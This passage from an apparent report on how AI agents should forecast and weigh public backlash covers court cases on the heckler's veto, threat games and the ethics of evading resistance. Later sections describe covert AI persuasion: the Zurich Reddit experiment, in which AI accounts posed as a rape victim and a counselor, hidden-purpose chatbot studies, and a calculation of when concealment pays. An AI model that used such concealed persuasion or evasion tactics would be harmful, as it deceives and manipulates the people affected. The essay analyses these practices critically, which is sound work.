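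The experiments used invented military incidents and measured opinions, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a dispute about bins. *Stand up like a Taiwanese* offers evidence of the same pattern outside experiments. It argues that Taiwan's public has become more defiant as pressure from China has increased, although Taiwan's much weaker position suggests that it should give in. Many other things changed in Taiwan over the same period, so this is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would provide.

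Dafoe and colleagues infer from historical cases that an incident provokes people more when it is public, explicit, intentional and disrespectful, and when nobody apologizes for it. The attack on Scott Shambaugh had almost all of these features when the agent published it. The experiments did not compare these features, so an agent should treat the list as reasonable guesses.

One could defend the cost-benefit theory by including loss of honor in the calculation, but the agent would then have to know how much honor is at stake, and an analyst can always choose a figure afterward that fits what people did. The agent may not need a theory of why people respond as they do. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly behavior shifts, rather than about what people are trying to maximize. An agent with records of earlier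 campaigns could estimate how complaints changed as letters became more forceful, without deciding whether residents were angry, proud or short of money.

Using a language model to simulate residents could reintroduce the simple cost-benefit theory. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models behave in decision tasks as consistent, rational agents focused on outcomes, and do not reproduce how people think. Simulated residents might therefore pay a fine that real residents would contest on principle.

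People can also make sensible decisions based on false beliefs. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) modeled users who choose well given what they remember, but whose memories fade. They tested the model on simulated users who had to remember an object to find their way through a maze. Their method could estimate how forgetful a user was from fewer than 100 steps, and an assistant could then decide whether to give direct advice or just a reminder. The method has not been tested on real people, but the distinction between needing advice and needing a reminder is useful. A resident who has forgotten two earlier letters will feel that an inspection came without warning. A reminder the week before might prevent more anger than a smaller fine would.

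### How many steps ahead to look

Residents may also anticipate the agent. If they expect it to soften its letters after complaints, they may complain to get softer letters. The agent could try to anticipate this, and residents could anticipate that in turn.

Game theorists study such reasoning with a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) sets out the steps. People who choose at random average 50. A player who expects this picks 33, one who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and the next step is 15. Repeating the step indefinitely leads to 0. In experiments, people mostly stop after one or two steps. If half of the players pick 33 and half pick 22, the winning number is about 18.5, and a player who picked 0 would lose badly.

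Deeper reasoning can also fail to help in more complex games. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. Strategic reasoning gave a clear advantage over primitive strategies only at the depth the game required, not when it was shallower or deeper. The human players, who did better than the language models, hardly changed their strategies when they faced different opponents. If residents are similar, most of them will respond to the letter itself and think little about the sender's strategy.

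For most of the public, then, the agent probably needs to look only one step ahead and predict how people will respond to each option. A second step makes sense for organized opponents with lawyers or long experience of dealing with the town, who may plan around the agent's next move or stage outrage to make the agent back down.

Predictions quickly become unreliable as the agent looks further ahead. If it predicts each step correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get two steps right 49% of the time and three steps right 34%. But stopping early carries some risk. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) warns that an agent that reasons more deeply can exploit one that reasons less deeply. This risk matters more when the other side is a capable AI agent than when it is a household.

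### When a simple rule is enough

Instead of using a detailed reaction model, an agent could follow a simple rule: ask people first, start small, and keep the action reversible. Asking can reduce the chance of backlash, starting small limits how many people a mistake affects, and keeping the action reversible makes a backlash less damaging.

Suppose the agent could withdraw its letters at the first sign of organized opposition, reducing the harm from a backlash from 40 to 15. The forceful letters would then be worth 5.5 and the plain ones 5.25, so the agent could use the forceful letters despite a 0.30 chance of backlash, without knowing anything more about residents. But withdrawing a letter doesn't make people forget it, so the agent should not assume that an action does little lasting harm just because it can technically be undone.

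Research on software updates gives the rule some support. In a review of that work, Lai reports that optional updates with clear settings help people adapt and reduce reactance. Collective protest is more likely when a company decides alone and users have few ways to object and would find it hard to leave. All three conditions applied to many of the people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. OpenAI could limit the damage within days because it could still restore the model.

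Asking residents what they want before acting takes time, and a public consultation can help opponents organize. Asking may also make matters worse if the agent then plainly ignores the answer.

A detailed model has to beat this rule by enough to justify building and using it. In the pilot example, always sending the plain letters gives 4 points per town. A reaction model that tries to tell whether the chance of backlash is 0.30 or 0.10 improves on that only if, like a pilot, it is right more than 75% of the time when it indicates low risk. People and language models both predict reactions to new interventions poorly, so many agents will not have a model that good. A reaction model is most likely to be worth building when an agent makes the same kind of decision many times and keeps records of what followed.

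The simple rule is least useful when delay is dangerous. An agent that has to warn a valley about a flood can't consult residents or begin with one street. But it may not need a detailed model. Suppose a forceful warning has a benefit of 100 and a plain one a benefit of 60, with the same chances of backlash, and the same harm from it, as in the letters example. The forceful warning is worth 88 and the plain one 58. Even if backlash against the forceful warning were certain, it would still be worth 60, more than the plain one.

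## Whose reactions should count

When a decision is less clear-cut than whether to send a flood warning, an agent that backs away from expected trouble gives the most influence to the people readiest to cause it. Suppose a town is considering a bus lane that would take away 500 residents' parking spaces. They dislike the plan but would only write polite letters. Another 20 residents would lose nothing, but they hate buses and would smash the new shelters. An agent that subtracts the expected harm from backlash from the lane's benefit will subtract very little for the 500 and a lot for the 20, which gives the 500 a reason to become more disruptive once they notice.

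Better forecasts don't remove this objection, because the more accurately the agent predicts who will smash shelters, the more reliably those people get their way. American courts have dealt with the same problem in cases about unpopular speakers. Lawyers call it the heckler's veto, in which hostile listeners silence a speaker by causing disorder or threatening to.

### The heckler's veto

In *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned, by five votes to four, the disorderly conduct conviction of Arthur Terminiello, a suspended Catholic priest. He had given an antisemitic speech to more than 800 people in a Chicago auditorium while a crowd of at least 1,000 outside threw bricks and bottles and broke about 28 windows. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict him if his speech stirred the public to anger or invited dispute. Justice William Douglas wrote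 that free speech is partly meant to invite dispute, and that governments may punish speech only if it is likely to cause a danger "far above public inconvenience, annoyance, or unrest". The Court did not decide whether the crowd's violence could ever justify convicting the speaker.

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 30-day sentence for Irving Feiner in *Feiner v. New York* (1951). Feiner, a student, addressed about 75 people on a street corner in Syracuse, insulting President Truman and the mayor and urging Black people to fight for equal rights. The crowd grew restless, and one man told the police that he would pull Feiner off his box if they didn't. The police told Feiner three times to stop, then arrested him. The majority held that the state had punished him for the reaction he caused, not for what he said.

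Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that the police should have protected Feiner, if necessary by arresting the man who threatened him. That man had his wife and two small children with him and apparently never got close enough to attack. Black warned that officials in any city could now silence speakers with unpopular views. EBSCO's *Feiner v. New York* describes the decision as tolerating more control over speech than is acceptable today.

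A later case began in January 1987, when about 90 people held a civil rights march in Forsyth County, Georgia, which had driven out its entire Black population in 1912. Some 400 opponents stopped them by throwing rocks and bottles. A week later 20,000 people marched and finished the route, protected by more than 3,000 police and National Guardsmen. The protection cost over $670,000. The county then passed an ordinance that let an official charge up to $1,000 for a permit, depending partly on the expected cost of keeping order. A white supremacist group, the Nationalist Movement, challenged the ordinance.

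In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Forsyth County's ordinance by five votes to four. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement*, reprint the central passage, in which Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that people whose views were "unpopular with bottle throwers" might have to pay more for a permit. The county had charged nothing for policing its Fourth of July parades, although they drew large crowds. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Forsyth County, Georgia v. Nationalist Movement* quotes Blackmun's conclusion that governments may not burden speech "simply because it might offend a hostile mob". The four dissenters wanted a lower court to determine first whether the county would base its fees on the hostility of crowds.

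The judges worried about officials as well as crowds. An official who is allowed to act on expected hostility has to estimate how much each message will anger people, and he can easily use that estimate to hold back causes he dislikes.

These rulings restrict governments, so an agent that campaigns for a private group is still free to keep quiet. But an agent that moderates a forum is in much the same position as the Syracuse police. If ten members threaten to flood the forum with abuse unless the agent deletes someone's acceptable post, deleting it gives them a heckler's veto. Under Black's approach, the agent would suspend those ten members and leave the post up.

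### Threats and sincere anger

Whether people gain from making a threat depends on what they expect the agent to do. Suppose a project would benefit the public by 6 units and harm a local group by 3. The group can retaliate, which would harm the public by 10 and the group itself by 4.

| What happens | Public | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels | 0 | 0 |
| The agent goes ahead and the group accepts it | 6 | −3 |
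| The agent goes ahead and the group retaliates | −4 | −7 |

If the group knows that the agent yields to threats, it will make one. The agent cancels the project, the group saves 3 without having to carry out the threat, and the public loses something worth 6. A group that stood to lose only 0.1 would have the same incentive to threaten, so the agent's decisions would no longer depend on how much harm a project does.

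If the group knows that the agent will not yield, it has to choose between −3 and −7 once the project goes ahead. A calculating group accepts the project and probably never threatens. The agent has to make its policy known beforehand, because the policy can't deter a group that doesn't expect it.

Firmness is less reliable when more projects will follow. The group loses 4 by retaliating once, but it would be better off overall if that persuaded the agent to cancel two later projects that would each make it lose 3.

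A reputation for firmness does not deter a group that is sincerely angry. Suppose retaliating gives the group satisfaction worth 5, more than the 4 it loses by doing so. The group will then retaliate anyway, and the public ends up with −4. If *s* is the chance that the anger is sincere, a firm agent's decision to go ahead is worth 6 − 10*s* to the public, which is positive only when *s* is below 0.6. The agent should also count the group's loss of 3 from the project, which lowers the threshold to 0.3.

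The agent therefore needs to distinguish sincere anger from calculated threats, but a test for sincerity helps only while few calculating groups can pass it. Suppose 100 groups each threaten to retaliate against a different project, but only the 30 sincere groups would do so. Each project brings the public a benefit of 6, and each retaliation does 10 in harm. An agent that always goes ahead produces a net gain of 300. Now suppose the agent cancels a project whenever the group seems sincere, and 27 sincere groups and 14 calculating ones pass its test. It goes ahead with 59 projects, three of which provoke retaliation, for a net gain of 324. If the calculating groups learn to feign sincerity and 28 of them pass, the net gain falls to 240, which is less than if the agent had ignored the test.

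Some signs of sincerity are harder to fake than others. A group is more likely to be sincere if it objected before anyone had the power to cancel the project, or if it keeps protesting after the decision is final. Its anger is also more convincing when it rises with the harm the project does rather than whenever the agent looks likely to give in.

Even these signs can mislead, because one campaign can contain both kinds of people. When elites lead the opposition, for example, they may be calculating while their followers are furious. In his dissent in Terminiello's case, Justice Robert Jackson described the rival rallies of fascists and communists as shows of force meant "to bully adversaries and to overawe the indifferent", but some of the people throwing bricks in Chicago presumably just hated fascists. A bluff can also become sincere, because a group that has threatened an agent in public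 may feel that its honor is at stake. That feeling made people more willing to fight in the military confrontations that Dafoe and colleagues studied.

The agent is also a poor judge of its own opponents, because anyone who wants to go ahead with a plan has a motive to believe that the opposition is staged. Terminiello told his audience that someone had trained the crowd outside that afternoon and that its leader was probably watching from across the street.

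The agent can avoid part of this problem by treating the group's loss of 3 separately from the threatened loss of 10. It could pay 3 to the people the project harms, whether or not they threaten anyone, and the public would still be 3 better off. If it paid only those who made threats, it would soon receive more threats.

### Warnings against reform

An agent can also overestimate backlash because opponents of reform often predict it. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia* (Driver, 2014) summarizes the three arguments that Hirschman found opponents had used since the French Revolution: that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something more valuable (jeopardy). Warnings of backlash are usually perversity arguments, which let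 people oppose a reform while claiming to share its goal.

Driver found all three arguments in the debate over the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars hotels and restaurants from turning away Black customers. Senator Barry Goldwater said it would require a police state and could destroy the freedom of the people it was meant to help. Robert Bork, then a law professor at Yale, predicted that it would worsen race relations and be impossible to enforce. William Rehnquist, a future chief justice, opposed a similar law in Phoenix, arguing that it would leave owner and customer "glowering at one another across the lunch counter". By the early 1970s, Bork and Rehnquist had renounced their opposition to such laws.

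Supporters of a cause also warn of backlash. In 2009 several gay rights organizations urged couples not to file federal lawsuits for the right to marry, warning that most such suits "will likely set us all back". Driver thinks a suit filed that year against their advice may have helped by drawing attention to the issue.

Hirschman acknowledged that an argument is not wrong just because people use it often. A collection of failed warnings also can't show how often such warnings come true. Some may well have been right, since many state legislatures passed new death penalty laws after the Supreme Court ruled against the death penalty in 1972. An agent should therefore give little weight to an opponent's warning by itself, and look at what happened after similar reforms.

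The forecast should also look far enough ahead. Driver describes the historian Michael Klarman's argument that the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, *Brown v. Board of Education*, left no room for moderate politicians in the South, and that the violence that followed in the 1960s turned Northerners toward civil rights laws. If Klarman is right, a forecast that stopped at the first reaction would have been right about the backlash but wrong about the ruling's effect.

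In April 1963, eight white clergymen in Alabama called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham "unwise and untimely" and blamed them for provoking hatred and violence. Martin Luther King Jr. replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that "wait" had almost always meant "never". Waiting can also do more harm than the backlash. If a reform does 6 units of good a year and would provoke a backlash that does 10 units of harm once, waiting two years for people to calm down loses 12 units of good.

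King also rejected the idea that peaceful demonstrators are to blame for their opponents' violence. He compared this to condemning a robbery victim because his money led to the robbery. He argued that the protests brought existing tension into the open. King foresaw the reaction, and wrote that direct action was meant to create enough tension to force a community to negotiate.

### Responsibility for what others do

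King's comparison raises the question of how much of the harm should count against a person who provokes free adults when they choose to react badly, and forecasts can't answer it.

Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think all foreseeable consequences count, whoever brings them about. If organizers expect ten people to get hurt at a march, it makes no difference on this view whether the cause is a collapsing platform or a violent crowd, because the injuries are the same.

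The first march in Forsyth County is a hard case for this view, which implies that 400 people could make a peaceful march wrong just by being willing to throw bottles. A consequentialist can reply that the march should go ahead because canceling it would encourage more bottle throwing. But this reply assumes that the bottle throwers would find out why the march was canceled. If the organizers could blame the weather and be believed, nobody would learn that violence works, and this objection to canceling would disappear. Yet the marchers' right to march would seem just as strong.

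On the opposing view, the wrongful acts of others count for less. Under English and American law, a free and deliberate act by someone else has traditionally been able to break the chain of causation between an earlier act and the harm. Black relied on a similar idea in his dissent in Feiner's case. He cited an earlier ruling that a city can keep its streets clean by punishing people who throw leaflets on the ground, but not by stopping someone from handing them out.

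Harmful disclosure is a hard case for this view. Suppose a housing charity's agent is about to publish a true list of tenants who have complained about a violent landlord, and predicts that he will attack them. Any attack would be entirely the landlord's wrong, but the agent would still be badly at fault if it published the list on the grounds that his crimes were his own responsibility.

The marchers chose to risk injury for their own cause, while the tenants never agreed to any risk. An agent should therefore give heavy weight to a foreseen wrong when it would harm people who have not accepted the danger. The agent can often reduce the harm without giving up its aim. The charity could publish the complaints without the names, and the second march in Forsyth County went ahead with police protection.

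Intention also matters. Jackson suspected that the organizers of Terminiello's meeting hoped to exploit the hatred he aroused. An agent that provoked its opponents to violence so that it could win sympathy would share the blame for the damage.

Much backlash involves no wrongdoing. Maintainers were entitled to criticize MJ Rathbun, and Iowans were entitled to vote against their justices. An agent can decide that its intervention is worth such a reaction, but it can't discount the reaction as somebody else's misconduct.

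### Rules for weighting reactions

An agent that counts all reactions equally doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. But this rule lets 20 people who smash bus shelters outweigh 500 who write letters, and it overlooks people who are harmed but don't react, such as those who lose their parking spaces without complaining.

If the agent instead discounts threats, it removes the reward for making them, but the public is harmed whenever it mistakes sincere anger for a bluff. Discounting threats would also penalize legitimate bargaining. A union that threatens to strike unless the company repairs a dangerous machine is making a strategic threat, and its members may have no other way to get the company's attention. The agent would have to distinguish threats to do something people are entitled to do, such as stop working, from threats of violence.

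Under a third rule, the agent discounts reactions that rest on denying other people's rights. It would give little weight to a restaurant owner's anger at having to serve Black customers, which seems right. But people disagree about which rights exist. Rehnquist, for example, presented the owner's choice of customers as a historic freedom. An agent sure of its own view could use this rule to dismiss almost any critic.

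The rule can also produce cruel results. In 1977 a small Nazi party planned a demonstration in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. Jack Miller Center's *National Socialist Party of America v. Skokie* recounts that the Illinois Supreme Court reluctantly refused to ban swastikas at the demonstration, holding that an expected hostile audience could not justify a ban in advance. Because the survivors who opposed the demonstration wanted to prevent legally protected speech, an agent that applied the rule mechanically would discount their distress, even though it was easy to understand.

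Finally, the agent can treat a reaction as evidence that it is harming people or acting without their consent. *If People Would Be Outraged by their Rulings, Should Judges Care* (Sunstein, 2007) considers the same kind of argument about judges, that if most people think a ruling is wrong, perhaps it is. Sunstein adds that the argument is much weaker if people share a bias or are following one another.

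A majority's judgment is more reliable when people form their opinions independently. Suppose each of 101 residents has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a plan is harmful. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time if 100 of them copy the first. An agent that receives hundreds of identical complaints should find out how many people reached that opinion themselves.

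Treating reactions as evidence is the best starting point, because it draws the agent's attention to the harm behind the anger. In the threat game, that harm is the group's loss of 3 from the project, which matters whether or not the group can retaliate. But people can be harmed without complaining, so the agent also has to look for harm directly. The rule also doesn't cover danger to bystanders, whom the agent needs to protect even from reactions that give it no reason to change its aim. People who smash bus shelters may have no real grievance, but the broken glass can still injure a passenger.

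### Who should choose the rule

Each of these rules involves a political judgment about whose objections deserve weight. If an agent made that judgment case by case, it would have the kind of discretion that troubled the Supreme Court in Forsyth County. The county's administrator had charged the Nationalist Movement $100, a bicycle race $25 and the Girl Scouts $5. He had no written standards, he didn't have to explain his decisions, and nobody could review them. An agent that handles thousands of disputes needs written standards, a record of its reasons and a way for people to appeal.

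A fixed rule may also suit an agent that forecasts poorly. Sunstein describes an argument that judges should be forbidden to consider the effects of public outrage, because they may predict those effects badly and may become too timid. He still thinks judges can legitimately consider outrage in rare but important cases, when ignoring it would make a ruling futile or self-defeating. In a companion article, *Backlash's Travel*, Sunstein (2007) concludes that whether courts should anticipate backlash depends on how capable the people involved are, and the same is probably true of agents.

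A town's elected council should choose the rule for the town's agent, because residents can vote the council out. A private campaign is a harder case because its operator would be tempted to classify every opponent as a bigot or a bluffer. Someone else therefore has to set a minimum standard, for instance that the agent must always count danger to bystanders. The company that built the model could set this minimum, but laws are a better source because the public has some say in them. If one company set the full rule for millions of agents, it would decide which kinds of protest work in many disputes it knows nothing about.

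Whoever chooses the rule should publish it. Firmness deters threats only if people know about it, and people can't challenge a rule they have never seen. The agent should report its forecasts in a form that lets others check how it applied the rule. The council needs to know whether the agent is advising against a bus lane because 500 people would lose their parking spaces or because 20 would break the shelters.

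## Anticipating resistance and getting round it

A published rule can settle whose reactions an agent counts, but the agent still has to decide how to respond to the reactions it predicts. An agent that can predict who will object to a plan, and why, can use that prediction to carry out the plan without provoking the objection. It could hide who is behind a message, disguise the message's purpose, approach only people who are unlikely to object, or move too slowly for anyone to notice.

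### Two ways to lower the same forecast

Suppose a town wants to close a small library to save money, and its agent predicts 300 complaints. The agent finds two plans that would each reduce complaints to about 50. In the first, the library stays open two days a week, regular users choose the days, and a van takes books to people who can't travel. In the second, the library closes completely, but the agent publishes the notice in August under the title "Service efficiency update", with a deadline for objections before most families return from holiday. An agent that judged resistance only by predicted complaints would rate the plans equally and probably choose the second, because it saves more money.

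The first plan accommodates people by removing the cause of the backlash. An agent can do this by changing the plan, asking for consent, offering a choice or compensating those who lose out. The second plan evades their resistance. Residents lose as much as under the original plan, and most also lose the chance to object.

To tell the two apart, the agent can make a second forecast of how people would react if they knew everything it knows. That forecast is still about 50 complaints for the first plan, but at least 300 for the second, and probably more because the August notice would itself make people angry. The difference between a plan's two forecasts shows how much of the expected calm depends on people's ignorance.

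Evasion also deprives people of ways to protect themselves. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts in which a chatbot tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted by questioning the chatbot's judgment, and one told it that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". That participant may have been wrong about the conspiracy, but this was a reasonable doubt to have about a language model, and someone who thought they were talking to a human would have had no reason to raise it.

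### Four hard cases

Polite wording usually accommodates people. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, a polite chatbot provoked less anger than a direct one, and few people would mind learning that an agent had chosen its words to avoid annoying them. But politeness can hide a message's content. If the last warning before a fine reads "you may wish to review your arrangements", the recipient may stay calm only because they have not understood it.

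A trusted messenger can help people judge a message or mislead them about it. Suppose a town asks a local doctor to explain a vaccination program. If she believes in the program and mentions that the town asked her to speak, listeners can decide how much weight to give her opinion. If the town pays her and she doesn't mention it, listeners will trust her partly because they wrongly think she is independent.

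Gradual rollout is harder to judge because starting small is normally good practice. A trial on one street lets residents find problems while the town can still fix them. But an agent could raise parking charges by 5% a month because nobody protests over 5%, and after a year they would be 80% higher. The same increases would be acceptable if the town announced the final price at the start, so that people could object to the whole change.

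Leaving out a true but inflammatory fact is the hardest case. Suppose an agent writes to residents about a planned hostel. It knows that one future tenant was convicted of theft twenty years ago, and that the company running the hostel had to close another one after a fire. Either fact would increase opposition. The agent should mention the fire, because residents need to know about it to judge whether the hostel is safe. It can leave out the conviction, because it has little bearing on the decision and disclosing it would expose the tenant to hostility. Some residents would disagree about the conviction, though, and an agent trying to get the hostel approved has an incentive to treat damaging facts as irrelevant.

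### Would the method work if people knew about it?

These cases suggest a publicity test, which a method passes if it would still work when the people affected knew the agent was using it. The August notice fails because it depends on residents not noticing it. The doctor's hidden payment and the unannounced series of price increases fail too, while ordinary politeness passes. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in 1795, holding that actions affecting other people's rights are unjust if their guiding principle can't be made public.

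The test can rule out legitimate secrecy. A women's shelter hides its address from violent partners, and a food inspector arrives without warning. Neither would work if the people it was aimed at knew the details. The solution is to apply the test to the general practice instead of each use of it. A town can announce that it makes surprise inspections without giving the dates, and the inspections will still work.

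A test of whether a plan would still work if it were public can also approve methods that are wrong. A landlord who openly threatens to evict anyone who complains will get fewer complaints, and the threat works only because tenants know about it. Kant noted that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his principles. Choosing targets who can't object may pass the test for the same reason. If an agent puts a noisy bus depot beside people with no lawyer and no time for meetings, they may know exactly why it chose them and still be unable to stop it. The agent therefore also needs to ask whether people could refuse or contest the plan without suffering too much for it.

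Finally, some methods still work when people know about them, but less well. A charity's appeal may raise $10,000 from people who don't know that a psychologist designed it and $8,000 from people who do. The test doesn't clearly show what the $2,000 difference means, because some donors may have noticed a trick while others may have become suspicious of an honest appeal.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

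An experiment by University of Zurich researchers is a real example of evasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written replies on the forum r/changemyview without saying that an AI had written them. The forum's almost four million users post their opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft report, describes how the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models saw only the post. In the personalized one, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on replies that had already won deltas. The system generated 16 replies, another model picked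 the best one, and the account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. According to the draft, a researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

Some of the accounts told lies that no human check should have let through, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

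The personalized replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. Profiling people therefore added almost nothing to the success rate. The draft covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team replied to, because it leaves out those that were later deleted, and this could have distorted the rates. More importantly, none of the AI replies were openly labeled as AI, so the results can't show whether hiding this made the arguments more persuasive.

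The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. In their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators said they would have refused permission if the team had asked. By the researchers' own account, the method could not pass the publicity test, because disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

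A commenter on the Retraction Watch article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that the researchers could have sought consent without giving the experiment away by asking members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for the sake of research. The commenter expected most members to say no, and added that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not seeking consent.

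The university at first defended publication, saying the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, though it formally warned the lead researcher. It later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews in future. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

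The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using their data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, so they lost almost everything they had hoped to gain because they were discovered. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit increased its efforts to verify that users are human, which may inconvenience people who had nothing to do with the experiment. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

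According to the draft, no user raised concerns during the four-month experiment that an AI might have written the comments. An agent that judged its work by complaints would have considered the experiment a complete success until the day of the announcement.

Openness has drawbacks as well. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account whose profile said it was an AI that checked facts and started debates. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or said they came from a bot. Later comments won some likes and agreement, but one user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. This was a small trial with no comparison group, so it can't show how much difference the honest profile made.

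### Eight weeks in secret or one open conversation

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

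The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift would have been about 1 percentage point for the campaign and 21 for the conversation. The 1-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Opportunities to persuade were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% of the group still had not received the message. Even among the people it reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

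The covert and open conversations differed in more than secrecy. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had received their last message days or weeks before. The results show that brief hints are weak, but not how well a long argument would work if its purpose stayed hidden.

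People also noticed the hints. On five-point scales, the covert group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. Their willingness to keep using it fell by 0.14 points, while their opinions of basic income moved by only 0.05. But they did not use the chatbot significantly less during the eight weeks, and they trusted it about as much as the others did. They knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive messages, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

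An open campaign has to find people willing to talk, whereas a covert one can reach anyone who uses the chatbot. If an open conversation moves 21 people in 100 and a covert campaign moves one in 100, the open campaign does better if more than about 5% of people agree to take part. Recruiting that many may be difficult, because the participants in the experiment were paid and few people discuss politics with chatbots by choice. Velez and colleagues cite figures from September 2026 showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. A covert campaign that moved one in 100 of 10 million users would also move 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election.

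### Hiding the machine and hiding the purpose

A better test of secrecy gives everyone the same conversation and varies only what they know about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran such a test with 1,500 adults in the UK. Everyone talked to a chatbot about a policy and knew the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting it. One group received no further information. A second saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

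Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label. When people could also read the instructions, it rose by only 6.3. The AI label probably made no difference because 98% to 99% of people in every group realized they were talking to a chatbot.

The label has not made written messages less persuasive either, though their origin is harder to guess. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but messages labeled as AI-written and those labeled as human-written did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

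Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open and less hostile to the opposing side when they thought its message came from an AI. A campaign may still want to hide its use of AI to avoid the reputational penalties that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found, but doing so is unlikely to persuade many more people.

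Hiding the purpose, by contrast, roughly doubled the effect in the UK experiment. People who read the instructions also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. But those instructions revealed both the purpose and the attempt to hide it. Some of the lost persuasion may have been a reaction to the attempted deception, so a campaign that was open from the start might lose less.

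Whether concealment works better than disclosure therefore depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose a campaign gains 12.6 points of support if it hides its purpose and 6.3 if it discloses it, and that discovery would erase the gain and lower support by another 20 points. Concealment then gives the better expected result if the chance of discovery is below about 19%. A single campaign might stay under that limit. But if an agent runs 50 secret campaigns, each with an independent 2% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 64%, and one discovery could lead people to investigate the rest.

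Only a few experiments address these questions, and most measured opinions within a single session. They suggest that an agent gains little by hiding that it is an AI or by dropping hints, but may gain a lot by hiding the purpose of a long conversation. An operator who relied on the consequences of discovery to keep an agent honest would have no protection when the agent was unlikely to be caught. The agent therefore needs a rule against such concealment that applies even when concealment would be to its advantage.

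### How an agent could learn to suppress complaints

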